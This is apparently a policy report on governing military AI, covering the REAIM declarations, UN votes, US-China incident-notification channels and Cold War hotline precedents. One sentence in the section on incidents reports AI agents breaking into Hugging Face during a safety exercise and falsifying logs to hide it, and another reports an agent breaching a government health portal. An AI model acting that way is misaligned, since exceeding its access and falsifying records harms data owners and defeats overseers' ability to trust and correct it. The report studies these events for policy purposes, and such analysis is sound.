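Finally, the army must be able to switch the system off. Software in a headquarters is technically easy to switch off, but people then have to do its work, and a commander who no longer has enough analysts will hesitate to turn it off when it begins to make mistakes. The headquarters would have to practise working without it. Switching off a weapon in flight requires a radio link or, if jamming cuts the link, a built-in limit that ends the mission.

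### Which duties the four texts contain

| Duty | REAIM, 2023 | Political Declaration, November 2023 | REAIM, 2024 | REAIM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | None | "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" | Encourages effective procedures | Conduct reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods |
| Testing | Warns against adopting AI without enough of it | Rigorous testing within well-defined uses, over the whole life cycle | Promises further talks on testing protocols | Write testing into procurement, and tie each system to the uses it was tested for |
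| Training | Personnel should "sufficiently understand" the systems | Train those who use or approve the use of AI, and counter automation bias | Promises further talks on training programmes | Structured training before operational use, including the chain of command |
| Responsibility | Humans remain responsible and accountable | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Responsibility can never pass to machines | Clear chains of command, individual responsibility and audit trails |
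| Switching off | None | Deactivation, as one example of a safeguard | None | None |

All four texts address human responsibility and training and show some concern for testing, but none requires a named commander. The 2026 text comes closest by encouraging clear chains of command so that individuals are responsible for operations. It also suggests that each government appoint a focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate policy, but that person would not answer for a particular strike.

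Only the Political Declaration mentions the ability to switch a system off. It calls for safeguards against failures, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Because this is only an example, a state could meet the measure in another way. The REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024 mention "appropriate safeguards" without listing any, and the 2026 text names loss of control as a risk but does not call for a way to regain it. A drafter who wants to make the ability to switch a system off a duty will have to take the wording from the Political Declaration and remove "for example".

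The wording on legal review also leaves gaps. The Political Declaration applies to every military use of AI, but it lists legal reviews only as one possible step. The 2026 text explicitly directs states to conduct them, but only for AI-enabled weapons, means and methods, and only as their existing legal obligations require. The headquarters in the example could avoid a legal review under either text. A better clause would require a review of any software that recommends targets, whether or not a government considers it a weapon.

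Between 2023 and 2026 the REAIM texts became much more specific. The latest text adds risk assessments before deployment, protection of data against tampering, and procedures for reporting incidents and learning from them. It also recognises that fatigue affects how well humans can supervise a machine. But it omits the Seoul text's sentence on nuclear weapons and its phrase about human judgement and control over the use of force. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the February 2023 version of the Political Declaration had 12 guidelines, one of which called for appropriate levels of human judgement. The November version has ten measures and likewise drops that wording, replacing it with "appropriate care".

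The texts also differ in what endorsement means. States that endorse the Political Declaration undertake to implement its measures, make their commitment public and release appropriate information about what they have done. The REAIM texts only "invite" governments, companies and others to act, and this includes the legal reviews in the 2026 text. That text lists more duties than the American declaration, but the governments that signed it made a weaker commitment to carry them out.

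The Global Commission on REAIM, an independent body that the Dutch government announced at the first summit, made five core recommendations in its final report of September 2025. The 2026 text includes only two of them, one on law and ethics and one on national policies that keep humans responsible, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The text leaves out a binding agreement on nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS thinks states were wary of paying for new bodies. A permanent dialogue would have given someone the task of asking governments between summits what they had done.

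### Who signed

| Text | States at the summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 80 | 57 | Yes | Yes, by most accounts |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Not adopted at a summit | 47 that month | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 90 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 at the close, 45 later | No | No |

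The Hague figures come from Just Security, which also reports that the organisers had not invited Russia and that India, Brazil and South Africa attended without endorsing. The count for the Political Declaration comes from Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and the South China Morning Post noted that China was absent from the declaration. The Seoul figures come from *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. For A Coruña, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, counted 35 endorsements on the last day. Three weeks later RSIS counted 40, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45.

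Accounts differ on whether China endorsed the 2023 text. Just Security, writing a month after the summit, lists every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia among the endorsers. RSIS agrees, as does Lee's 2024 Reuters report from Seoul, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. But the Reuters report in Dawn says China stayed out of both earlier summits' texts. That report describes the two texts as a single "blueprint for action", the name of the Seoul document only, so it probably applied China's refusal in Seoul to The Hague as well. The official record is the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), which a negotiator should check before reminding Beijing that it endorsed the text.

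Support fell sharply, from 61 states in Seoul to 35 in A Coruña. States can add their names later, so this comparison uses counts taken at about the same stage. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves more than their adversaries do.

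Each explanation is plausible, but none is sufficient. The Political Declaration was also fairly concrete, and it attracted 47 states within nine months when Washington was asking its allies to join. This suggests that the lack of a powerful sponsor mattered at least as much as the detail. Fear of falling behind Russia doesn't neatly explain the list either, since Finland, Norway and Ukraine signed while Poland and the three Baltic states did not. Legal reviews and training records also seem unlikely to put an army at much of a disadvantage.

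### Why a similar text won 167 votes

While REAIM lost signatures, the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI kept nearly all their votes. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, sponsored both resolutions. In 2024 the First Committee approved the draft of resolution 79/239 by 165 votes to 2, with six abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against it. A year later the committee approved the draft of resolution 80/58 by 163 votes to 5, with five abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. This time the United States, Israel and Burundi also voted against. The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5.

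At least 122 of those 167 states are missing from Spain's list of endorsers, largely because most of them did not attend the A Coruña summit. An Assembly vote total includes every member that votes, while a summit's list includes only the governments that choose to endorse its text.

Voting in the Assembly also differs from endorsing a text at a summit. In the Assembly, a delegate has to vote yes, vote no, abstain or stay away, and a yes vote on a popular text needs no explanation. At a summit, a country stays out unless it acts to endorse. A foreign ministry that wants to endorse may first need the approval of the defence ministry, whose officials will ask what the country would have to do. If China and the United States are both staying out, few people will notice that another country has done the same.

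Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 mostly create work for the United Nations. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, and to catalogue proposals for rules. The second arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The Pathways to Action instead asks armed forces to keep audit trails and rewrite their procurement rules.

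According to the United Nations voting record, China neither opposed resolution 80/58 nor abstained on it, but two months later it declined to endorse the summit text. The United States rejected both, so it can't be objecting only to the detail in the Pathways to Action.

Some observers blame the UN resolutions for drawing states away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading, because the same two governments sponsored both efforts and meant them to complement each other. Whatever the sponsors intended, a busy foreign ministry may well feel that it doesn't need to sign another text in February after voting for a resolution on military AI in December. The 167 votes show how many governments want to keep talking, but the 45 signatures are a better guide to who might accept specific duties.

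### Are procedural duties the easiest start?

Advocates usually argue for starting with testing, legal review and accountability because these duties add little burden and match what many armed forces already do. The Pentagon already had its directive on autonomous weapons when it adopted ethical principles for all military AI in February 2020. NATO's members agreed on principles in 2021, which led to plans for a review board and a certification standard. For these countries, endorsing a text on testing and legal review mostly meant describing existing policy.

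Testing is harder for a small army that buys its software abroad. It may have no engineers who can run 3,000 trials, and the supplier may refuse to share its training data or earlier test results. The 2026 text acknowledges such differences and recommends regional centres and exchanges of good practice. An exporting state could do more by requiring its companies to hand over the test record with the product. That would also help the buyer's lawyers, who otherwise have to rely on sales material when they review a system.

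The fit with existing practice also makes it hard to tell whether endorsement changes anything. The American and NATO procedures came before the texts, so the texts cannot have caused them. Better evidence would be a defence ministry that created its first review procedure after endorsing a text and gave the endorsement as a reason. Neither Just Security's account of the first summit nor the RSIS review of all three summits offers such a case. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued that the Seoul text would not advance governance unless countries committed resources to carrying it out. Endorsers of the Political Declaration promised to publish information on implementation, so a proposer can reasonably ask them for an example.

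Rivals would still see little of the results, and summary figures can mislead them. If a ministry reports that it approved all 50 systems it reviewed, its engineers may be excellent, or its lawyers may never object. The number of systems approved only with restrictions or sent back for more tests would be more informative, and a ministry could release it without naming any weapon.

Campaigners also object that such duties may make the weapons seem acceptable. A government that has tested a weapon and reviewed its legality will find it easier to argue that no ban is needed. According to Just Security, Stop Killer Robots said the 2023 initiatives lacked political vision and called the commitments weak. At the Hague summit, the computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether the "responsible AI" approach could prevent unethical uses at all. A week later, Latin American and Caribbean governments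 met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

The texts give the critics some support. The 2023 text warns about premature adoption, but the same sentence warns that adopting AI too slowly may bring a military disadvantage. The Seoul text stresses that responsible use need not hamper research and development. These sentences encourage governments to acquire the technology at least as much as they encourage caution.

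However, some advocates of a ban have since decided that they can support both a ban and agreed procedures. Austria, which Just Security counted among the states seeking a complete ban, did not endorse the Hague text but is on the Spanish foreign ministry's list of endorsing states for 2026. Chile, which proposed elements of a new framework for autonomous weapons with Brazil and Mexico in 2021, is also on the list. They may have concluded that a treaty is years away and that armies will use untested software in the meantime. The danger of legitimising weapons seems greatest when a government offers procedures as a substitute for a ban. Drafters can reduce that danger by stating that a successful review does not mean the endorsing states accept that type of weapon. The Political Declaration has only a milder clause, which states that it is without prejudice to discussions elsewhere.

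Procedural duties are an easy start for a group of willing states, but they have not proved easy for rivals to agree on. A state gains from testing its own software whatever its adversaries do, yet the United States and China declined to sign a non-binding text that recommends it. Governments may reject even undemanding duties because they dislike the forum, the sponsor or the idea of being told how to run their armies.

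The next opportunity is the fourth REAIM summit, which Kenya will host in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027. According to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026), it will focus on practical implementation. RSIS had already suggested that REAIM stop producing outcome documents. One proposal could be for each government to bring a page setting out which changes to a military AI system require a new legal review and new tests. The page would reveal nothing about any weapon, and other armies could copy it. A government without such a rule would have to write one before the summit.

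## Setting up notification of AI incidents between rivals

China and the United States declined to sign the REAIM text in February 2026. Seven months later they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

### Why rivals accept warnings before limits

According to War on the Rocks, great powers are unlikely to accept limits on military AI soon. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in new ones. Neither the United States nor China knows how much of an advantage military AI will bring, so each would have to accept a limit without knowing what it was giving up. A channel for warning each other about AI incidents requires little from either side and doesn't affect who is ahead.

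In spring 2026, during the war on Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because an AI chatbot wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. An analyst at US special operations command had used the chatbot to study the ship. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board it before a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells this from a CNN story that cited four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York, where American officials proposed the channel. The commentary suggests that the story led to the proposal, but neither government has linked them.

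The channel is also easy to keep separate from the rest of the rivalry. According to the same commentary, the US trade representative kept chip export controls off the agenda, and the talks went ahead even though American agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of copying US models. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. According to VOA, he said the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

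### The hotline between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, American staff needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct communications link. Each had to keep its end working at all times and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The link was for emergencies, which the memorandum left each side to define.

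The hotline between Washington and Moscow connected teleprinters, not the red telephones people often picture. Each side wrote in its own language, and writing gave leaders time to choose their words and avoided interpreters' mistakes. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Operators sent test messages every hour.

In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US carrier aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet radar operators could see the aircraft and, without his message, might have taken the flight for an American attack on Egypt. A government whose software has done something alarming has the same problem, because its rival can see what happened but not why.

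A second agreement, in 1971, was more precise about when to send a warning. Each side had to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on its missile warning systems or signs of interference with them, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty to notify depends on an observable event and its possible consequence, so neither side has to establish the cause first.

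The two governments later expanded these channels. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which gave officials below the top leaders a permanent line, and in 2013 they extended the centres' role to cyber crises. According to War on the Rocks, President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the US election, so rivals can also use a channel built for accidents to make accusations.

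### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed each other throughout the 1960s. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the Walker, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies reached the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

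The agreement regulated how ships and aircraft behaved but did not limit either side's fleet. Ships watching the other side had to stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Crews could no longer simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots could not simulate attacks on ships either. Each side had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of activities on the high seas that would endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchanged information about collisions and other incidents through naval attachés at their embassies.

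The agreement also required an annual review. Delegations of naval officers, led by admirals, met alternately in the two capitals, without the press, and went through the year's incidents case by case. A captain who harassed a foreign ship therefore knew that an admiral of his own navy might have to defend his behaviour to the other side. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington cut many other contacts.

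In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents had become far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He was speaking for one of the parties, and the agreement can't explain the whole decline because relations were generally improving at the time. But when relations worsened again around 1980, the navies did not return to their earlier behavior, which suggests that the rules and reviews made some difference of their own.

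The agreement did not prevent every dangerous encounter. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships sailing through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. The agreement's rules were written for the high seas, and the two governments disagreed about the right of warships to pass closer to the coast. They settled that question in a 1989 joint statement.

### Incidents without a captain

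Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in *AI and International Stability*, which the Center for a New American Security published in January 2021. The agreement would adapt the 1972 model to autonomous military systems, especially in the air and at sea, mainly to reduce doubt about whether a human intended what a machine did. Separately, they suggested that states mark their autonomous systems so that others can recognise them, and declare some areas off limits to such systems.

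The 1972 agreement is hard to adapt to uncrewed vessels because it told captains to keep clear of other ships but set no minimum distance. The two navies had discussed fixed distances and could not agree on any. This did little harm while experienced officers judged what was safe, but an uncrewed vessel needs a number or a formula in its software. Rivals do not have to choose the same one. They could tell each other how their vessels will behave near foreign ships, for example that they turn away at one nautical mile and never follow a ship that changes course to avoid them.

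Later proposals covered more than vehicles. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2023 by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, includes crisis hotlines and the sharing of information about AI incidents among its measures. It is the proceedings of a workshop organised by OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory. The problem became real for software without a vehicle in 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who doubts that Washington or Beijing would know how to assure the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate.

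### What China and the United States agreed

The two governments announced the arrangement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. China's state news agency reported that they agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese announcement still uses "AI".

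The announcements otherwise match, but largely because both are short. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

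The United States and China seem to want different things from an incident notification channel. Bessent described a direct line that lets either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Chinese media account Yuyuan Tantian, which cites people close to the negotiations, would have the two governments first define a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces this agenda. Bessent's version could start with two duty officers and a secure line. The Chinese list could take years to negotiate, and penalties for not reporting might make the channel feel like a treaty to the Americans.

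It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The first was in September, when He and Bessent discussed AI within the existing trade talks, according to a commerce ministry briefing reported by China Central Television. Experts expected the second around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and reached the understanding on human involvement that Bessent later described. According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Five days later, a commentary in Caixin still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. Taiwan's United Daily News gave the date as the 27th, but there is no confirmed account of a meeting that day. Anyone who wants to build on the dialogue should ask either government when the two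 sides last met and who attended.

The trade talks are an odd place to handle military accidents, because Bessent and He can reach their presidents but neither commands military forces. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has instead proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. According to The Straits Times, a government whose AI had behaved strangely could use the line to say that the incident was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The rival would then be less likely to assume an attack. Saying that the incident is still under investigation is the most useful message, because a government can send it within minutes without admitting anything.

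The US and Chinese militaries already have places to discuss this. Their Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A separate group on maritime safety met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air that year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Shanghai meeting is the closest present-day equivalent to the Cold War reviews, and uncrewed vessels would fit the group's agenda. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum on accident prevention. Progress has been slow because US administration officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

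### An uncrewed vessel off course

A hypothetical case shows what a channel for reporting military incidents would have to handle. At 03:00 an unarmed, uncrewed survey vessel is travelling at 12 knots, eight nautical miles outside a rival's territorial waters. Its navigation software restarts, loads an old route and turns the vessel towards the coast. It will enter the rival's waters at 03:40.

The owner's control room first has to notice the problem. It can't rely on the vessel's own reports if the faulty software produces them, so a simple separate unit on board, with its own satellite receiver, should compare the vessel's position with a stored boundary and raise an alarm. The alarm sounds at 03:10. The watch officer twice orders the vessel to stop, and by 03:15 knows that it is not responding.

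A sensible rule would require notification when an uncrewed vessel has ignored commands for five minutes and could, within an hour, enter the other side's waters or come close to its warships. An officer can check both conditions on a screen. If the trigger were "serious malfunction", the officer would have to consult an engineer and then a lawyer while the vessel travelled another mile every five minutes.

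The officer fills in a form that both navies agreed on beforehand and sends it at 03:18, with 22 minutes to spare.

| Part of the message | In this case | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hull number, photograph, 12 metres long, no crew | How many such vessels the navy has, and where |
| Movement | Position, course and speed at 03:15 | How the owner tracks it |
| Danger | No weapons or explosives on board | What its sensors can detect |
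| Cause | Nobody ordered this course; under investigation | The fault and the software version |
| Action | Owner is trying to stop it; a recovery ship will wait outside the line | Radio frequencies and control codes |
| Request | Keep 500 metres away; hold fire unless it endangers someone | The purpose of the voyage |
| Next message | 03:45, or earlier if it stops | |

The message should go to the duty officer in the rival navy's operations centre, who needs standing authority to pass it to patrol ships at once. The foreign ministry should get a copy. Most such incidents would not need a president's attention. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, and a form could include a box to flag such incidents.

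A code that stops the vessel would be more useful to the coastal navy than any explanation. But if the same code works on the whole fleet, sharing it would let the rival disable every vessel. The owner could give each vessel its own stop code and change it after use, or fit a clearly marked stop switch on the hull. Either option would make the vessel easier to capture, so a navy may accept them only for unarmed types.

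The arrangement must also cover what happens to the vessel. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater research drone in the South China Sea, and returned it after five days of protests. A promise to return an unarmed vessel within a fixed time would help, though it would not stop the other side's engineers from inspecting it. Navies can limit what those engineers learn by designing such vessels to erase sensitive data when they lose contact. At the next annual review, the owner would tell the other side in general terms what went wrong and whether it had fixed the fault.

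A similar procedure could cover incidents that start with a company's software. Paul Triolo, an adviser on China and technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments before the two governments could notify each other.

### When a warning doesn't work

A rival may not answer when called. In August 2022 China suspended its military hotline with the United States after the US House speaker visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Chinese officials also refused to take American calls during the February 2023 incident over a Chinese balloon in American airspace. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until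 the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

A written form suits this system better than a telephone call. The duty officer only has to confirm receipt, which doesn't commit Beijing to anything, and the warning has arrived even if a reply takes a week. Daily test messages would show whether the line works and whether someone is reading. The sender can also broadcast the basic facts on the international radio channel that all ships monitor, so that the patrol ships near the vessel hear them directly. Designers can do little to stop a government from cutting the channel in protest, except make it too routine to be worth cutting. The naval reviews of the Cold War survived partly because they were technical and drew little public attention.

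A government could also send a vessel into its rival's waters on purpose and then report a malfunction. The rival can partly guard against this by considering when the message arrived. Suppose that 90 per cent of such incursions are accidents, and that owners send a warning before the vessel crosses the line in 70 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate cases, because a warning gives the target time to prepare. After an early warning, the chance that the incursion is an accident rises from 90 to about 98 per cent. Without one, it falls to 75 per cent, and a later claim of malfunction doesn't raise it, since a liar would make the same claim.

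These figures are invented, and a clever rival would learn to send early warnings too, but the annual review would show if one navy's vessels kept malfunctioning near the same submarine base. The agreement should also state that claiming a malfunction doesn't excuse the owner from paying for damage. This would make false claims less attractive and keep some pressure on the owner to test its software.

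Disputes over the threshold for notification are more likely than lies. Huxiu's commentary says China wants equal terms and fears that Washington alone would define a serious threat to national security. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold could miss an intrusion that looks like preparation for an attack. Triolo would include an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country, which may harm nobody and could produce a large number of notifications.

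Too many notifications would be a problem because officers stop reading messages that never matter. If a navy has 200 uncrewed vessels and each loses contact once a week, reporting every case would produce about 29 messages a day. If the navy reported only the cases that also met the distance condition in the example, and one in 500 did, it would send about 21 messages a year. Two lists would work better than a single definition: events that each side must report and events that it may report. Each side would also have the right to ask about anything else. The annual review could move items between the lists.

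The near-boarding of the Chinese cargo ship would probably appear on neither. The analyst stopped the operation before it reached the ship, so Beijing had nothing to misread, and no government is eager to tell a rival that it almost raided one of the rival's ships because of a chatbot. Yet much of what both sides could learn would come from such near misses. They might exchange accounts of a few at the annual review, without dates or locations, once they have practiced with easier cases.

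A notification channel doesn't help if events move faster than people can exchange messages. Defensive software that responds to an intrusion by itself, the case that worries Jiang, could provoke retaliation before anyone has read a message. Software could send the first message automatically, but the other side's software would then have to assess whether it was true, and an attacker could forge one. It would be safer for each side to slow the exchange down by letting its software block an intrusion at once but requiring a person to approve any action inside the other country's networks. This rule would limit what AI may do, much like the proposed red line around nuclear command systems, and governments that wanted only a channel may find that it doesn't work without such a limit.

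## Choosing the forum and the legal form

China and the United States could agree on an incident channel between themselves, but a rule on autonomous weapons concerns many more states. Its sponsor has to decide which governments to bring together, whether a single objection can block agreement, and whether to seek a political commitment or a legally binding one.

### Six routes compared

The speeds and likely members in the table are generalisations from past cases, and there are exceptions to all of them.

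| Route | Who can block it | Speed | Military powers it is likely to include | What it binds them to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national statements | Nobody outside each government | Days to months | Any that see an advantage, even rivals | Their own words, which they can change |
| Bilateral deal | Either government, and sometimes a legislature | Months to years | The two whose conduct matters most for a given risk | Whatever they choose, as law or as a promise |
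| Coalition declaration | Nobody: objectors stay out | Months | The sponsor's friends | A political promise |
| General Assembly resolution | Only a large group of states | One autumn session | All can vote, but the United States and Russia have recently voted no | Nothing in law |
| Consensus treaty | Any participant | Years, or never | Most of them, if it succeeds | Legal duties, probably mild, for states that ratify |
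| Treaty outside the consensus body | Nobody: objectors stay out | Just over a year in the two main precedents | Few of the largest | Strict legal duties for states that ratify |

Governments can use national statements to make large commitments quickly. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. The two governments did not have to negotiate a text or persuade a parliament, but they could not check what the other had done.

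A bilateral agreement can be legally binding and still take effect quickly. The Incidents at Sea Agreement entered into force the day the United States and the Soviet Union signed it, because the United States treated it as an executive agreement. A treaty in the American sense needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later. Anyone who wants the United States to join an agreement should find out early whether the text would have to go to the Senate.

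The sponsor of a coalition declaration controls the wording, but states that dislike it can stay out, as China and the United States did at the 2026 REAIM summit. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution despite such objections, as it did with resolution 80/23, which six nuclear-armed states voted against.

The Assembly can also adopt a treaty that a few states have blocked elsewhere. India blocked the test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, so Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Five days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Both treaties had wide support, and most major powers had helped to write them and did not vote against them. Going to the Assembly would be less useful if the United States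 and Russia were blocking a treaty. A drafter should also avoid the test ban treaty's rule that it can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, because some of them never have.

Each CCW protocol takes effect once 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. Russia could therefore let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass without joining it. A government that uses its veto anyway is probably worried that other states, courts and journalists would judge its conduct against the protocol even if it didn't join.

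Legal status has made little difference to whether states kept their commitments in wartime, according to Scharre and Lamberth's survey of past cases. But it matters domestically, because parliaments pass laws to carry out a treaty, prosecutors can enforce those laws, and a new defence minister can't abandon the commitment just by announcing it.

### From the first mandate to the experts' text

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the CCW told the chair in November 2013 to hold informal talks with experts on autonomous weapons, but did not ask the experts to draft rules. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the Fifth Review Conference then created the GGE to continue their work.

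By 2018, 26 countries supported a complete ban on "killer robots", and many of them wanted formal negotiations to begin in 2019. Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"* quotes the campaigner Mary Wareham naming Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents. The group recommended more non-binding talks.

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, ended in much the same way. Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu* reports that 68 states had called for a legal instrument. HotNews' *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași* names Russia, India and the United States among those that doubted the need for one. The parties told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

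In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the group of experts a more definite task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. Reaching Critical Will reports that the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, though it did schedule the 2026 sessions. At the last of these, in September 2026, the experts adopted their text on human judgement and control. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of its membership.

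### The votes in the First Committee

Since 2023 the First Committee has voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons every year, and the requests have become more ambitious.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York, open to all states | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | That the CCW complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
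| 2026 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The 2023 figures come from the United Nations. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) gives the result and wording of 29 October 2026. The full Assembly later adopted the first three resolutions with 152, 166 and 164 votes in favour. The last figure is recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

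Support hardly changed as the requests grew, and the sponsors kept their majority, but the group of opponents changed. nd's *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter* reports that Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against in 2023, while the United States voted in favour. In 2026 the five opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, which has the most advanced military AI. India was no longer an opponent. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained.

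Some governments may have voted for this resolution without supporting a treaty, because the passage Løvold quotes asks for negotiations on "an instrument", which could mean guidelines. Three weeks later, in Geneva, about 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, according to Khaama Press, which draws on Reuters. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because the CCW has fewer members than the United Nations, but a sponsor planning a treaty should start from the lower number when estimating support.

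### The Seventh Review Conference

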